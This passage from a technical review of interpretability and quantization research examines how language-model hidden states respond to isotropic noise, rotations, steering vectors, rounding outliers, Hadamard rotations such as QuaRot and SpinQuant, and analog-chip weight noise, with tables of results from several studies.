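| 0.50 | 60° | 1.73 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 3.87 | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 90° | no original content left | 20.7% |

The decline looks steady, but the smallest rotation is 41 degrees, about where the plateau ended in GPT-2, so these figures can't show whether Llama has a plateau at smaller angles.

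They also aren't a straightforward test of robustness, because the experiment included only transplants that had already succeeded, which fixed the starting value at 100 per cent. Some of those transplants probably succeeded so narrowly that almost any change would have made them fail. But with a random vector, the model still gave the right answer a fifth of the time, perhaps because disrupting the last token of a prompt that forbids showing working is sometimes enough to make the model write out its reasoning.

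*NoisyCoconut* (2026) tests smaller amounts of noise, which it adds to hidden states to make a model produce varied lines of reasoning. It measures the amount as the length of the noise divided by the length of the state. As this ratio increased, accuracy in every model tested followed an S-shaped curve, staying fairly stable at first, then falling steeply and levelling off near random guessing. At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy was within 2 to 5 per cent of its value without noise. That ratio turns a state by only 11 degrees, so noise slightly reduced accuracy even well below 40 degrees.

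Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed far more of the network. In eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, they applied dropout or Gaussian noise to every attention and MLP output, in every layer, at every token of one sentence. To check comprehension, they showed a model two sentences on different topics, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked an easy question such as which sentence was about animals.

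Each range in the table starts at the highest strength at which a model could not yet identify the disturbed sentence and ends at the highest strength before its comprehension score fell below 95 per cent. Dropout at rate p typically produces an error √(p/(1 − p)) times as long as the block's output, and the third column is calculated from this ratio.

| Model | Dropout rate | Error at upper limit, relative to output | Gaussian noise per coordinate | Upper noise limit ÷ lower |
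|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14–0.68 | 1.5 | 0.006–0.014 | 2.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06–0.46 | 0.9 | 0.003–0.010 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10–0.52 | 1.0 | 0.001–0.004 | 4.0 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26–0.66 | 1.4 | 0.02–0.08 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10–0.46 | 0.9 | 0.05–0.10 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18–0.54 | 1.1 | 0.10–0.22 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012–0.52 | 1.0 | 0.009–0.04 | 4.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36–0.86 | 2.5 | 0.14–0.27 | 1.9 |

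At the upper limits for dropout, the error in each block's output is about as large as the output itself or larger, and the models still answer correctly. Gaussian noise has a fixed size per coordinate, so its effect depends on how large a model's block outputs are. The Gaussian limits for Mistral and Seed differ by a factor of almost 70, which is therefore only weak evidence about which model is more robust.

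The comprehension test is lenient. The noise never touches the token embeddings, so the residual stream still contains a clean copy of words such as "dogs". The other sentence is undisturbed, so a model could answer by elimination, and there are only two possible answers. The noise limits therefore mark the level at which a model loses the gist of a sentence. It would start to make mistakes in, say, a calculation at a much lower level.

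### When one per cent is too much

One of the small addition models that Menary and colleagues trained is far more fragile. This pre-norm transformer has 10 layers and 512 coordinates, and it normally predicted 91.4 per cent of tokens correctly in sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846). Random changes of 1 per cent in the lengths of its query, key and value vectors, applied in all layers at once, reduced its accuracy by about 10 per cent or more.

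Such a small change can matter because softmax exponentiates the attention scores. If a token's key grows by 1 per cent, a score of 20 rises by 0.2, which raises that token's weight relative to the others by 22 per cent. A head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token can tolerate this, but a head that mixes several tokens will mix them in the wrong proportions.

The results fit this explanation. Menary and colleagues added noise of a few per cent to the queries and keys of selected attention heads. The noise did little harm when they added it only to heads that gave one token at least 95 per cent of the weight. Most of the harm came from heads whose largest weight was below 70 per cent, but they caution that this may instead be because such heads are more common or more important to the model.

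Isotropic noise usually changes a vector's length only slightly. In this model, where a query has 64 entries, the noise would have to be about 8 per cent as long as the query to change the query's length by 1 per cent. Even noise of that size is far smaller than the dropout errors that the larger models tolerated. The tasks probably explain much of the difference in tolerance, since each digit of a sum has one right answer, whereas many words in a sentence indicate its topic.

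### Whether tolerated noise is invisible

A model could not answer questions about noise that fell only in directions its later layers ignore. Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models can answer such questions by showing them two sentences, adding noise to one, and asking which it was. All eight models reached about 80 per cent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 per cent. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did so at noise strengths that left their comprehension above 95 per cent.

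Several controls support this result. The models passed comprehension questions whose correct answer was the undisturbed sentence about half the time, so they were not simply favouring the disturbed one. They did not generally assign lower probabilities to disturbed sentences, and most assigned a higher probability to a disturbed second sentence than to an undisturbed one. They also kept the ability when they were not told that a disturbance was coming.

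Models could also report noise without a comparison. Each model was shown a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. When no one had, every model answered yes at most 12.6 per cent of the time. At the upper limits of noise, most models answered yes at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and 95.9 per cent for Gaussian noise. Llama, Olmo and Gemma did less well.

Qwen3-32B could tell the two kinds of noise apart to some extent. When asked to choose between "masking" and "jitter", it correctly chose "jitter" for Gaussian noise up to 86.7 per cent of the time, though it otherwise picked the two labels about equally often. None of 50 pairs of control labels produced the same pattern.

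These results rule out the strongest form of the protective claim, that the noise has no effect on later layers. They are compatible with a weaker form, because a model could detect the noise even if only a small share of it reached the directions that later layers read. Each model also fails to locate noise that is weak enough. For Gaussian noise, this happens over roughly the lowest quarter to half of the strengths at which comprehension stays intact.

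### Random directions at a single token

A second study found that models almost never detected random noise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten words in a prompt and added a vector to the hidden state of one of them at one early layer. The model had to name that word's position or answer "none". The vector usually represented a concept, but as a control they substituted random directions of the same length, with 180,000 trials per model. The table gives the results when the positions were labelled 0 to 9.

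| Result | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of added vector, relative to the state | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Concept vector: correct position | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Random vector: correct position | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Random vector: any position | 3.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Nothing added: any position | 3.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

Adding random vectors made the models no more likely to report a change than adding nothing did. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was added rather than to the fact that something was added.

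However, the figures show slight detection of random vectors. When Qwen and Llama did name a position after a random vector was added, they were right about a quarter of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The comparison with concept vectors also favours concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for them and kept only the concepts that models located most accurately.

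The experiments differ in how much of the network they disturb as well as in the dose:

| Model | Tokens disturbed | Place | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Last | After the first layer | Rotation of 40° | Output barely changes |
| Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic | Last | One layer at a time | Rotation of 41° | 82.5% of successful transplants still work |
| Eight models, 8B to 36B | One sentence | Every attention and MLP output | Dropout error 0.9 to 2.5 times the output | Easy questions still at least 95% correct |
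| Small addition model | All | Queries, keys and values in every layer | 1% of vector length | Accuracy falls by about 10% or more |
| Three models, 4B to 12B | One | One early layer | 3 to 6 times the state | Models rarely locate random noise |

The number of layers disturbed does not seem to explain the conflict over detection. Noise from one early layer becomes a smaller share of the hidden state as the state grows, but when Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only the first third of layers, models located the noise slightly better than when every layer was disturbed. The number of tokens may matter more, although most models still reached 90 per cent accuracy on sentences of three tokens.

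The form of the question probably matters too. Fornasiere and colleagues made models choose between two sentences, so even weak evidence could decide the answer. Zou and colleagues allowed "none", which a model can give whenever it is unsure. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It located noise well when choosing between two sentences, but was much less reliable when Fornasiere and colleagues asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed. Asking it to choose between two tokens, one with a random vector added, would show how much of the conflict between the studies comes from the "none" option.

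## Which directions change the output

The third premise is that hidden states vary mostly in the directions that later layers use. The directions with the most variance may not be the ones the output is most sensitive to, so we have to measure sensitivity separately and compare it with variance.

### Sensitivity at one hidden state

Mudarisov and colleagues measure sensitivity with the matrix K, which gives the KL divergence that any small push causes. For a state with 4,096 coordinates, K has nearly 17 million entries. They avoid computing them all by multiplying K by chosen vectors, which takes three steps:

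1. Calculate how fast each logit changes when the hidden state moves along a vector v.
2. Subtract the probability-weighted average of these changes from each one, and multiply the result by that token's probability.
3. Carry the result back from the logits to the hidden state through the same derivatives. This gives Kv.

Repeating these steps finds the most sensitive directions, which are the top eigenvectors of K. Averaging over random vectors v also gives K's participation ratio, which estimates how many directions account for most of the sensitivity.

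They applied the method to ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and SmolLM families. At each layer, they treated the top eigenvectors as the output-relevant subspace and the directions orthogonal to it as nearly neutral. They then moved hidden states the same distance in each and ran the rest of the model. At almost every layer, moving them within the output-relevant subspace caused a KL divergence orders of magnitude larger than moving them in the orthogonal directions, and the gap usually widened in later layers. The participation ratio grew with depth but stayed far below the width of the hidden state. They plot the ratio as curves and give no exact values.

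Sorting the directions by sensitivity before comparing them accounts for some of the gap. The size of the gap is still informative because it comes from running the model and not just from derivatives.

However, noise in the nearly neutral directions can still do harm because there are so many of them. Suppose 10 of 4,096 directions are each 100 times as sensitive as each of the others. The other 4,086 then account for 80 per cent of the expected damage from isotropic noise. If the 10 are 1,000 times as sensitive, the others still account for 29 per cent.

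The low rank of K also has an explanation that doesn't depend on the geometry of hidden states. If only two next tokens are possible, a small perturbation can change the output only by changing the gap between their logits, so K has a single sensitive direction. With m possible tokens, it has at most m − 1. Real models give some probability to every token, but most of it usually goes to a few. Averaging K over a small sample still leaves a limit. The paper's representative runs use 32 texts, so with five plausible tokens in each, the average could have at most about 128 sensitive directions.

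K also covers only the prediction at one position. A perturbation that leaves the next token unchanged may still affect later tokens, because attention at later positions uses the perturbed state.

Compression provides a practical check, because removing directions that barely affect a model's output should do little harm. Mudarisov and colleagues used K to decide how many directions to keep in each layer. When they discarded 5 or 10 per cent of the total sensitivity, perplexity in several small and medium models rose less than when every layer kept the same number of directions. Some Llama and Gemma models benefited little. The comparison mainly tests how many directions each layer needs, rather than which ones.

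In another experiment, they trained compressed models with an extra penalty on errors in sensitive directions, using a simplified K that skips the layers between the hidden state and the output. They tested three training losses, with 14 matched comparisons under each loss. The penalty lowered perplexity in 8, 9 and 10 of the 14, where chance would give about 7. With the first loss, it raised the average perplexity.

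### The estimate of 86 to 94 per cent

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94 per cent of the space is inert. They based this estimate on the covariance of hidden states, counting the singular values above a fixed cut-off of 0.01. However, their proof is about the Jacobian, and they cite these counts in it as if they were the Jacobian's ranks.

Their own logit measurements allow a rough test. If 94 per cent of the directions were inert, the part of a random vector in the active directions would have about a quarter (√0.06) of the vector's length. If 86 per cent were inert, it would have a little over a third. Assuming that a steering vector lies entirely in the active directions and that the logits are equally sensitive to all of them, a random vector of the same length should change the logits about a quarter to a third as much.

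Adding a random vector orthogonal to the steering vector moved the logits 54 to 84 per cent as far as steering did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen. These results do not support the idea that most of the space is inert, though the output could still be more sensitive to some active directions than to others.

Venkatesh and Kurapath use the same data to compare two changes. One adds an orthogonal vector to the steering vector, and the other replaces the steering vector with a random one. Adding moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing. If the logits were equally sensitive to all directions, this ratio would be 0.71, because replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length moves the state √2 times as far as adding a vector of that length. The ratios for Qwen, 0.67 to 0.73, are close to this. The lower ratios for Llama are what we would expect if the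 logits are more sensitive to the steering vector than to a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead take the ratios as evidence that orthogonal directions are less disruptive.

They also found that adding random orthogonal vectors hardly changed how formal, polite or positive the generated text was. Both results can be true, because a vector can change many logits without making the text more or less formal.

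### Sensitivity and variance

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared the effects of perturbing GPT-2 small's layer 6 hidden states in several kinds of direction. They perturbed every position in about 2 million tokens of web text and averaged the KL divergence. This follow-up work made Heimersheim less confident in his earlier comparison of real and random directions.

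The problem lay in how that comparison chose directions. Moving a state A towards another state B means adding a multiple of B − A, which removes part of A as well as adding part of B. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also used the difference between two other states, neither of them A. Their results, from the largest average effect to the smallest, were:

| Direction of the push | Average effect on the output |
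|---|---|
| From the original state towards another, real or artificial | Largest |
| Difference between two other real states | Smaller |
| Difference between two artificial states with the covariance of real ones | About the same as the row above |
| Isotropic random direction | Smallest |

The first row suggests that much of the earlier effect came from removing the original state. The two middle rows suggest that real states are no more effective than artificial ones with the same covariance.

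The last two rows bear on the third premise. For small pushes, the average KL divergence is proportional to tr(K)/d in isotropic directions and to roughly tr(KS)/tr(S) in directions drawn from the covariance S. The second is larger only if hidden states tend to vary more in sensitive directions. It is larger in this layer of GPT-2 small, so variance and sensitivity are aligned on average, and isotropic noise changes the output less than noise of equal length that follows the covariance of real states. Lee and Heimersheim caution that the pattern was less clear in individual curves than in the averages.

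Features from sparse autoencoders also changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Whether they changed it more than the covariance-matched directions depended on the autoencoder. Features had stronger effects when the autoencoder used fewer of them at a time. Features from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output had weaker effects than those from ordinary autoencoders, perhaps because their directions are more isotropic.

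In earlier experiments, replacing a hidden state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder changed the output far more than adding isotropic noise of the same length as the reconstruction error. The difference mostly disappeared when the comparison used covariance-matched noise instead, though the match varied between layers. Isotropic noise can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm other errors of the same size cause.

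Guda's summary of *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports a more direct test of high-variance directions. Guda applied a fixed random rotation within a chosen group of directions at every generation step, at a layer about 70 per cent of the way through each model. When the group contained the highest-variance directions (excluding the direction of the predicted token), the first generated token changed for 64 per cent of prompts. When it contained 12 random directions, the text first changed after about 23 tokens on average.

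High-variance directions clearly matter, but this doesn't show that the output is more sensitive to a push of equal length along them. Rotating a component moves the state by an amount proportional to the component's length. Twelve random directions out of 4,096 typically hold only about 5 per cent of a state's length, so rotating within them disturbs the state much less than rotating within the high-variance directions. Later layers can also undo part of a disturbance. In the models without experts, when the highest-variance component was rotated once at an early layer, it returned to within about a degree of its original direction by the second-to-last layer.

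Guda also finds that the unembedding vector of the predicted token lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance, and considers this near-right angle striking. The overlap is small, but larger than chance would produce. Angles of 84 to 87 degrees correspond to cosines of 0.05 to 0.10, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which puts them within about one degree of a right angle.

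The high-variance directions are still not identical to the directions that change the output, as massive activations and the low-variance directions found by Anthropic's Jacobian tool show.

### A random vector can change more than a steering vector

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) found that a steering vector did not change the output of GPT-2-XL far more than a random vector of equal length did. If random directions were mostly neutral, the steering vector should have had a much larger effect. GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and its hidden states have 1,600 coordinates.

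One experiment compared a steering vector with a random vector. The steering vector was the hidden states for "Anger" minus those for "Calm" at layer 20, and the random vector was scaled to the same length at each position. Across dozens of prompts, the random vector systematically caused a larger KL divergence in the next-token probabilities than the steering vector did. Yet completions with the random vector looked much like those of the undisturbed model. They remained coherent even when the random vector was scaled up tenfold, which made it nearly ten times as long as the hidden state.

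A larger KL divergence does not necessarily mean a larger change in meaning. For instance, increasing the total probability of angry words from 0.1 to 1 per cent gives a KL divergence of only 0.007. Shifting two equally good continuations from 50–50 to 60–40 gives 0.02, though a reader might not notice the difference. Turner and colleagues similarly conclude that the steering vector's effects are more targeted.

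The result is still hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 small experiments, because "Anger" minus "Calm" is a difference between two real states. But Lee and Heimersheim averaged over many such differences, and a single one may be atypical. They also disturbed every position, whereas Turner and colleagues added their vector only near the start of each prompt and read the predictions at later positions, so its effect had to pass through attention.

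Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements show a third pattern. Steering had a larger effect than an orthogonal random vector in Llama, and about the same effect in Qwen. We can't assume that random directions are neutral in any particular model, even if they have less effect than steering on average.

### Mixtures of two directions

The theory of computation in superposition makes a more specific prediction. If a network corrects interference between features, it should respond more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equally long push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction, and test it mainly in Gemma 2 9B:

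1. They take the last token's hidden state at layer 2 for 30 short web texts, and rotate each state towards a chosen direction.
2. At each angle, they measure how far the state at the second-to-last layer has moved, and take the median over the texts.
3. They find the largest response that each of two directions produces alone, and set a threshold at half of the smaller one. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that exceeds this threshold.
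4. They repeat the measurement for mixtures of the two directions, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, as φ goes from 0 to 90 degrees.
5. They fit an exponent p to the resulting angles.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, and s the sine for a mixture. The fitted curve is

(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

Suppose each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. An even mixture then breaks it at 30 degrees if p = 2, at about 32 degrees if p = 2.42, and at 45 degrees if p is infinite, in which case each direction has an independent threshold. An exponent p above 2 means that the model responds more to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

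They tested three kinds of direction that might be features. Contrastive directions are differences between average states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. MELBO directions come from a search for vectors that change later layers as much as possible. The third kind came from a sparse autoencoder. The controls were principal components, isotropic random directions, and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired states. The last column of the table, calculated from the mean exponent, gives the extra push (measured by the sine) that an even mixture needs when both pure directions are equally sensitive.

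| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The random differences are the most useful control, because they inherit the covariance of real states but don't correspond to a concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. When they changed the layer, threshold, response measure, kind of text or model, the mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. The six models included versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

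The effect is consistent but small. An even mixture of two contrastive directions needs only about 6 per cent more push than either alone. The MELBO result is also weaker evidence than the others, because its interval barely excludes 2 and the search selects directions where the response peaks. Mixtures of such directions would tend to have less effect in any network whose response isn't quadratic, whether or not the directions are features.

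The fit divides the push along each direction by the push needed to break that direction's plateau, so the exponent doesn't measure sensitivity. Principal components could be far more sensitive than random directions and still have an exponent of 2. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

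Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a push v as an increasing function of

Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p

where each f_i is a feature direction and w_i is its weight. With p = 2, this sum is a quadratic form, like the one for K. A quadratic form in d dimensions has only d eigenvalues, so it can't single out more than d directions.

If three equally weighted features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the squared dot products of a length-1 push with the features add up to 1.5 in every direction. A push along a feature therefore has no more effect than any other push of the same length. Unequal weights would make the response largest along one axis, but mixtures of the stronger features could then have more effect than the weakest feature alone.

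An exponent p above 2 removes this limit but doesn't guarantee that features stand out. In the same plane, pushes between features still have more effect than pushes along them when p is 3, and the features stand out only when p exceeds 4. Directions in a hidden state are much less crowded, so a smaller exponent can be enough.

The fit also assumes that the other features contribute almost nothing, which may be false when there are many. Suppose 20,000 features have equal weights and random directions in 768 dimensions, and the true exponent is 3. Every push overlaps slightly with thousands of features, and their combined contribution is about 1.5 times that of the feature the push is aimed at. This shrinks the difference between pure directions and mixtures, so the fitted exponent would be only about 2.3.

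Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their exponents may also be too low because a contrastive direction only approximates a true feature. They examined this in a toy network that removes noise from an input with only two features on. The network has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Along the true features, the exponent p was 3 to 3.4, and it was highest in the network with the most features. When the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models.

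The toy network shows that the method can detect feature-specific error correction, but it resembles a transformer only loosely. Its weights are random, and only two scaling factors are fitted. Its activation function, the cube of tanh, is very flat near zero, so it suppresses weak signals by design. The features share neurons inside the network, but each has its own input coordinate, so they don't overlap in the space where the pushes occur, unlike features in a residual stream.

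Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the results for language models have other possible explanations. The model may be generally robust around familiar states, which could also explain plateaus. Or hidden states may lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface, and later layers may return slightly displaced states to it without treating any fixed direction as a feature. In either case, the model would still favour the candidate directions over their mixtures. A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature, since their preliminary searches for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

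### One subspace or many directions

The protective argument is simplest if the same small subspace matters for every input. Superposition suggests instead that important directions are spread across the whole space. The argument is still compatible with superposition if the model is sensitive to a different small subspace for each input.

Suppose the output at each hidden state depends on 10 of 4,096 directions. If these are the same 10 for every text, engineers can discard the other 4,086. If each text has its own 10, about 410 texts could together use every direction, and none would be safe to discard. In both cases, on average only 0.24 per cent of the squared length of isotropic noise falls in the 10 directions that matter for a given text, because the noise doesn't depend on which directions those are.

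The evidence favours a sensitive subspace that is partly shared across texts. A few plausible next tokens limit the sensitivity matrix, so the subspace should change when those tokens change. But Lee and Heimersheim found different average effects for isotropic and covariance-matched pushes. The effects would have been the same if sensitivity, averaged over texts, were spread evenly over all directions.

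The experiments on mixtures show that the response to larger perturbations isn't quadratic, but they don't establish how many directions matter. They used only 33 contrastive directions, which could all fit inside a small fixed subspace. To show that a model has more important directions than coordinates, researchers would have to test thousands of directions.

Whether a direction changes the output also depends on the size of the push. K describes the effect of very small pushes, which often stay inside a plateau, and the plateau-breaking angle describes where the plateau ends. In an English sentence, a small push along a direction for the Haskell programming language may have almost no effect on the output, but a large enough push may change it. Testing increasingly large pushes along directions that are neutral according to K, in many different texts, would show how many of those directions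 stay neutral.

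## Rounding error, faulty hardware and reworded prompts

Gaussian noise added to a hidden state in an experiment favours no direction, by construction. The disturbances that occur in practice are less evenly spread across directions. Rounding error depends on the largest entry in a vector, a hardware fault can change a single number, and rewording a prompt replaces one hidden state with another that the model produces from real text.

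### How one outlier spoils the rounding

Suppose four coordinates of a hidden state are 0.4, −0.9, 1.3 and 60, so the last is an outlier. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, describe the most common way to round such a vector, called absmax quantization. With 8 bits, it works as follows:

1. Find the largest absolute value, 60.
2. Divide it by 127, the largest whole number the format uses. The result, 0.47, is the step between neighbouring values.
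3. Divide each entry by the step and round to the nearest whole number. This gives 1, −2, 3 and 127, which are the numbers the computer stores.
4. Multiply by the step to recover approximate entries.

With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the step is 60/7, or about 8.6. The table compares the recovered entries.

| Original entry | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, without the outlier |
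|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.37 |
| −0.9 | −0.94 | 0 | −0.93 |
| 1.3 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | – |

Four bits are enough for the three ordinary entries on their own, but the outlier makes the rounding steps so large that all three round to zero. The error is then (−0.4, 0.9, −1.3, 0), the ordinary part of the state with its signs reversed, so it lies entirely in directions that the hidden state uses.

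With finer steps, the error in each entry can be anything up to half a step in either direction, whatever the entry's size. Such error is close to isotropic, as Q-WAM found in a robot-control model. But the outlier still determines the size of the error.

### Protecting the outlier coordinates

Dettmers and colleagues rounded the hidden states and weights of five models to 8 bits and measured perplexity on web text.

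| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding (32 bits) | 25.7 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 bits, one scale for each whole matrix | 87.8 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 14.6 | 19.1 |
| 8 bits, one scale for each token | 35.8 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| As above, with outlier coordinates in 16 bits | 25.8 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 12.5 |

With a single scale, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than a model a tenth of its size. Giving each token its own scale helped only partly, because the outliers occur at almost every token. A separate scale for each coordinate would isolate the outliers, but a matrix product sums over all coordinates, so the hardware can't factor the different scales out.

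In the largest model, a 2,048-token text could produce 150,000 outliers, but they all fell in at most seven coordinates, which made them easy to find. LLM.int8() multiplies every coordinate with an entry of 6 or more in 16 bits and the other 99.9 per cent in 8 bits. This restored the original perplexity almost exactly and used about 0.1 per cent more memory.

Dettmers and colleagues link the failure of ordinary rounding to outliers that spread to every layer at around 6.7 billion parameters. Model size can't fully explain the failure, because protecting outlier coordinates also improved the smallest model from 35.8 to 25.8.

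### Spreading outliers over all coordinates

Rotation removes outliers without treating any coordinate specially. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have size 1/√d but vary in sign. In a state with d = 4,096 coordinates, it spreads an outlier of 60 across all of them, adding 0.94 or −0.94 to each. If the other coordinates are about 1 in size, the largest rotated coordinate is about 4.5. The 4-bit rounding step shrinks from 8.6 to about 0.64, and the typical error per coordinate is about 0.19.

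The rotation R doesn't change what the network computes at full precision, because QuaRot adjusts the weights to compensate:

1. It moves RMSNorm's learned factors into the matrices that read the normalised state. The remaining step only divides by the root mean square, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so Norm(Rh) = R Norm(h).
2. It multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by R, so the stream carries Rh instead of h.
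3. It replaces every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, WRᵀ · R Norm(h) = W Norm(h), and each block computes the same values as before.

The stored weights absorb this rotation, so it adds no computation when the model runs. MLP neurons also have outliers, but the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs would change the results. QuaRot therefore rotates the neuron activations at run time, just before the MLP's output matrix, and builds the reverse rotation into that matrix.

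Llama 2 70B kept 99 per cent of its accuracy on zero-shot tasks with weights, activations and stored keys and values in 4 bits, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, average accuracy was 35.1 per cent with plain rounding and 71.0 per cent with SpinQuant. Without the extra run-time rotations, SpinQuant reached only 61.0 per cent, so outliers inside the blocks matter as well as those in the residual stream.

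Massive activations are harder to spread out. A Hadamard rotation turns an entry of 1,000 into 15.6 or −15.6 in every coordinate. The 4-bit step is then about 2.7, and the typical error of 0.8 is nearly as large as an ordinary entry. A general random rotation does worse because its matrix entries vary in size, so one coordinate might receive as much as 58. This probably explains why *DFRot* (2024) traces the advantage of Hadamard rotations at 4 bits to the few tokens with massive activations. Giving those tokens more weight when refining the rotation lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 70B by 0.98.

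*OffQ* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding remains unreliable even after the best rotations. To address this, it uses a special Hadamard rotation that makes the outlier add the same offset to every coordinate in a group. This offset can be subtracted before rounding, so the 16 available values only have to cover the ordinary variation.

Concentration in a few coordinates therefore makes hidden states more vulnerable to rounding error, contrary to the protective argument. Rotating the hidden states fixes this without changing the full-precision output, the covariance spectrum or the mean cosine. Since the rotated states are just as anisotropic, the damage must come from how the original states line up with the coordinate axes. Isotropic noise on the hidden state would do the same expected damage before and after the rotation.

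### Training models without outliers

Developers can also prevent outliers from forming. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with three changes. They used the Muon optimiser, which avoids Adam's bias toward particular axes. They also gave each normalisation layer one learned scaling factor instead of one per coordinate, and added a learned matrix that redistributes the sizes of the embeddings.

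After 4-bit rounding, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the Gaussian value) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. The changes added only 2 per cent in training overhead.

This is good evidence that outliers depend on the training method. It also fits the theory that Adam and the learned factors of RMSNorm make some axes special, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. A kurtosis near the Gaussian value means no coordinate dominates, but the states could still be strongly anisotropic along directions that aren't coordinate axes.

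*TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that discourages extreme activations. This reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20. The resulting models could train in an 8-bit format in which standard training collapsed, and they performed about as well as models trained in 16 bits, with 36 per cent higher throughput. They also tolerated one of the simplest kinds of 8-bit rounding, which uses a single fixed scale for each matrix.

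### Noise in analog chips

An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device and multiplies by passing currents through a grid of these devices. The stored weights are never exact. If every weight in a matrix has an independent error with standard deviation σ, each entry of the output for an input x has an error with standard deviation σ‖x‖.

This noise is spread evenly over the outputs, so it fits the second premise better than coarse rounding does. But its size depends on the length of the input, including any outlier. After normalisation, an outlier accounts for most of that length and leaves the ordinary entries small compared with the noise. Rotation doesn't help, because it preserves both the length of the input and the length of the part made up of ordinary entries.

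In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) tested Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, while simulating the errors of a real 64-core chip. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over nine benchmarks, and the accuracy on one of them, school arithmetic.

| Version of Phi-3-mini | Average, no chip noise | Average, chip noise | Arithmetic, no chip noise | Arithmetic, chip noise |
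|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 62.0 | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| Trained for analog chips | 68.4 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Trained for 4-bit weights | 65.7 | 60.6 | 69.9 | 60.1 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit weights | 67.6 | 43.7 | 74.8 | 17.0 |

The original model lost 21 points on arithmetic but only 2 on easy science questions. The noise also reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from 82 to 73 per cent, though this varied considerably between simulated chips.

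The SpinQuant version was the most accurate of the 4-bit models without chip noise and by far the least accurate with it. Büchel and colleagues conclude that such methods give no robustness to analog noise. SpinQuant combines rotation with 4-bit rounding, so their results don't show that rotation itself makes a model fragile. The SpinQuant version of Llama 3.2 1B lost 9.4 points to chip noise, about the same as the original model's 9.8.

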